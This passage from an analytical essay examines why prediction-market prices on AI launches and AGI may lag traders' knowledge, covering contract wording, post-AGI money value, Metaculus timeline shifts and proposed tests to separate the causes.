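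Kalshi avoids the problem of definition by asking what OpenAI will announce, but this makes technical knowledge less useful. Suppose Alice's test is right 80% of the time, but there is a 20% chance that wording will decide the outcome, effectively at random. A good result then justifies a price of only 74%, and her signal carries 0.173 bits of information instead of 0.278.

Narrower contracts have their own problems. Kalshi's LiveBench market listed contracts for nine companies, all of which pay nothing if an unlisted company wins. Eight experts put the chance of that at 9.5%, so fair prices for the nine contracts would add up to about 90 cents, not a dollar. Another weekly market settles based on votes at Arena, a site where users choose which model's answer they prefer. According to Asterisk, AI experts don't consider this a credible measure of which model is best. An employee may know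 exactly how well her company's model performs and still lose money because users vote for another one.

### When money is worth less if you win

A price can also differ from traders' beliefs because they expect to value money differently after AGI. If AGI makes everyone rich, an extra dollar will matter less to the people who bet on it, and if it kills everyone, they won't be able to spend their winnings.

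Metaculus forecasters expect the world economy to be growing at about 7.4% a year five years after AGI. If it grew at that rate instead of 3% for five years, incomes would end up 23% higher. Someone who values an extra dollar in inverse proportion to her income would then value each dollar won at 81 cents. If she thought AGI was 60% likely, she would pay no more than about 55 cents for the contract, even with no delay in payment. The risk of extinction would lower that limit only slightly for these forecasters, who put it at 1% within five years of AGI. Someone who expected a 50% chance of extinction, and no change in income otherwise, would pay at most 43 cents.

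The bias can also go the other way. The same forecasters expect only about 40% of Americans to have jobs five years after AGI, compared with around 60% in recent years. A programmer who expects to lose her job might pay more than 60 cents, because the contract would pay out just when she needed the money.

None of this necessarily delays information. If a dollar after AGI is worth 81% as much to a trader as a dollar otherwise, the odds implied by the price she'll pay are 81% of the odds she believes. News that doubles her odds also doubles the implied odds, so the price still moves when the news arrives, even though the implied odds remain too low by the same factor.

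### How timeline forecasts have moved

Metaculus has the longest public record of forecasts about general AI. Its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* opened in January 2020 and can stay open until 2200. Within a few years, the median forecast had dropped by about 25 years, to January 2026, according to The Decoder. It has since moved in both directions.

| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
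|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2026 | |
| June 2025 | February 2027 | |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| By October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between June 2025 and June 2026, the median forecast moved back by 16 months, even though the year's news had, on balance, made forecasters slightly more optimistic about the pace of AI progress. A forecast has to move back when a year passes without an announcement. In June 2025, forecasters put a 25% chance on an announcement by November 2025, 50% by February 2027, and 75% by December 2029, which implies roughly a 37% chance by mid-June 2026. Ruling out the dates that had passed moves the median to around the start of 2029. The June 2026 median was about half a year earlier than that.

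Over the next few months, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved almost 10 months earlier, and the one for general AI moved more than two years earlier. The passage of time can't explain these changes, because it pushes forecasts later. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model came back online in July after a suspension under US export controls, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September. Four readings in 20 months are too few to show whether the forecasts jumped after either event or moved gradually.

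Some specialists had shortened their forecasts earlier in the year. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April. He changed it partly because METR's tests suggested that the length of coding task AI could complete was doubling every 4 months, rather than the 5.5 he had previously estimated, and partly because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. By August the group's forecasts had shortened only slightly further, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

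In June, Metaculus's median forecast was still in 2028, and it moved forward only after that. Kokotajlo and his colleagues were forecasting a different milestone, so this is only weak evidence that the crowd was slow. If the crowd did lag behind them, strategic waiting by insiders wasn't the reason, because Kokotajlo and his colleagues relied largely on public test results.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, seems to offer better evidence of drift. Over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Prices and forecasts shouldn't move predictably, so this pattern may seem to show that people were ignoring information.

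However, these errors aren't independent. Nearly all the forecasts depended on one unknown, the general pace of AI progress, so if progress was faster than expected, almost everybody would be wrong in the same direction. Eighteen months of forecasts is therefore closer to one observation than to hundreds. The leaders' better record could mean that they had private information, or that they are always optimistic and happened to be right this time.

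### Telling the causes apart

Locked-up money is the easiest cause to rule out, because its effect depends on how long the money is tied up. In August 2026, the eight experts gave Anthropic a median chance of 35% of leading the LiveBench coding ranking at the end of the year, while Kalshi's price was close to 60%. With four months to go, the cost of tying up money could explain only about one cent of that gap. Seven of the eight experts thought the outcome would depend mainly on whether OpenAI released a new model in its Codex series. Some OpenAI staff probably knew more about that than anyone trading legally could, so the exclusion of their information from the market is a plausible cause of the disagreement. The experts or the traders may also have been wrong.

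On launch contracts, it is hard to tell whether traders delayed betting on what they knew or learned it late. The Google case suggests comparing an employer's records of when someone opened a file with the exchange's records of when that person bet. Nobody has published such a comparison for a large set of AI launches. It would also miss employees who never bet. If the price doesn't move until the announcement, those employees may have feared prosecution or had nothing to add, and the price would look the same in either case.

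For AGI contracts that run into the 2030s, the public record doesn't show which cause is responsible. A flat price could mean that tying up money for years costs too much, that traders don't trust the wording, or that nobody knows anything worth trading on. An exchange could test the first explanation by listing the same question with several deadlines and paying interest on only some of the contracts. If a major release moved the prices of the interest-paying contracts but not the matching ones, the delay would come from the cost of tying up money. If neither moved, paying interest alone wouldn't remove the delay.
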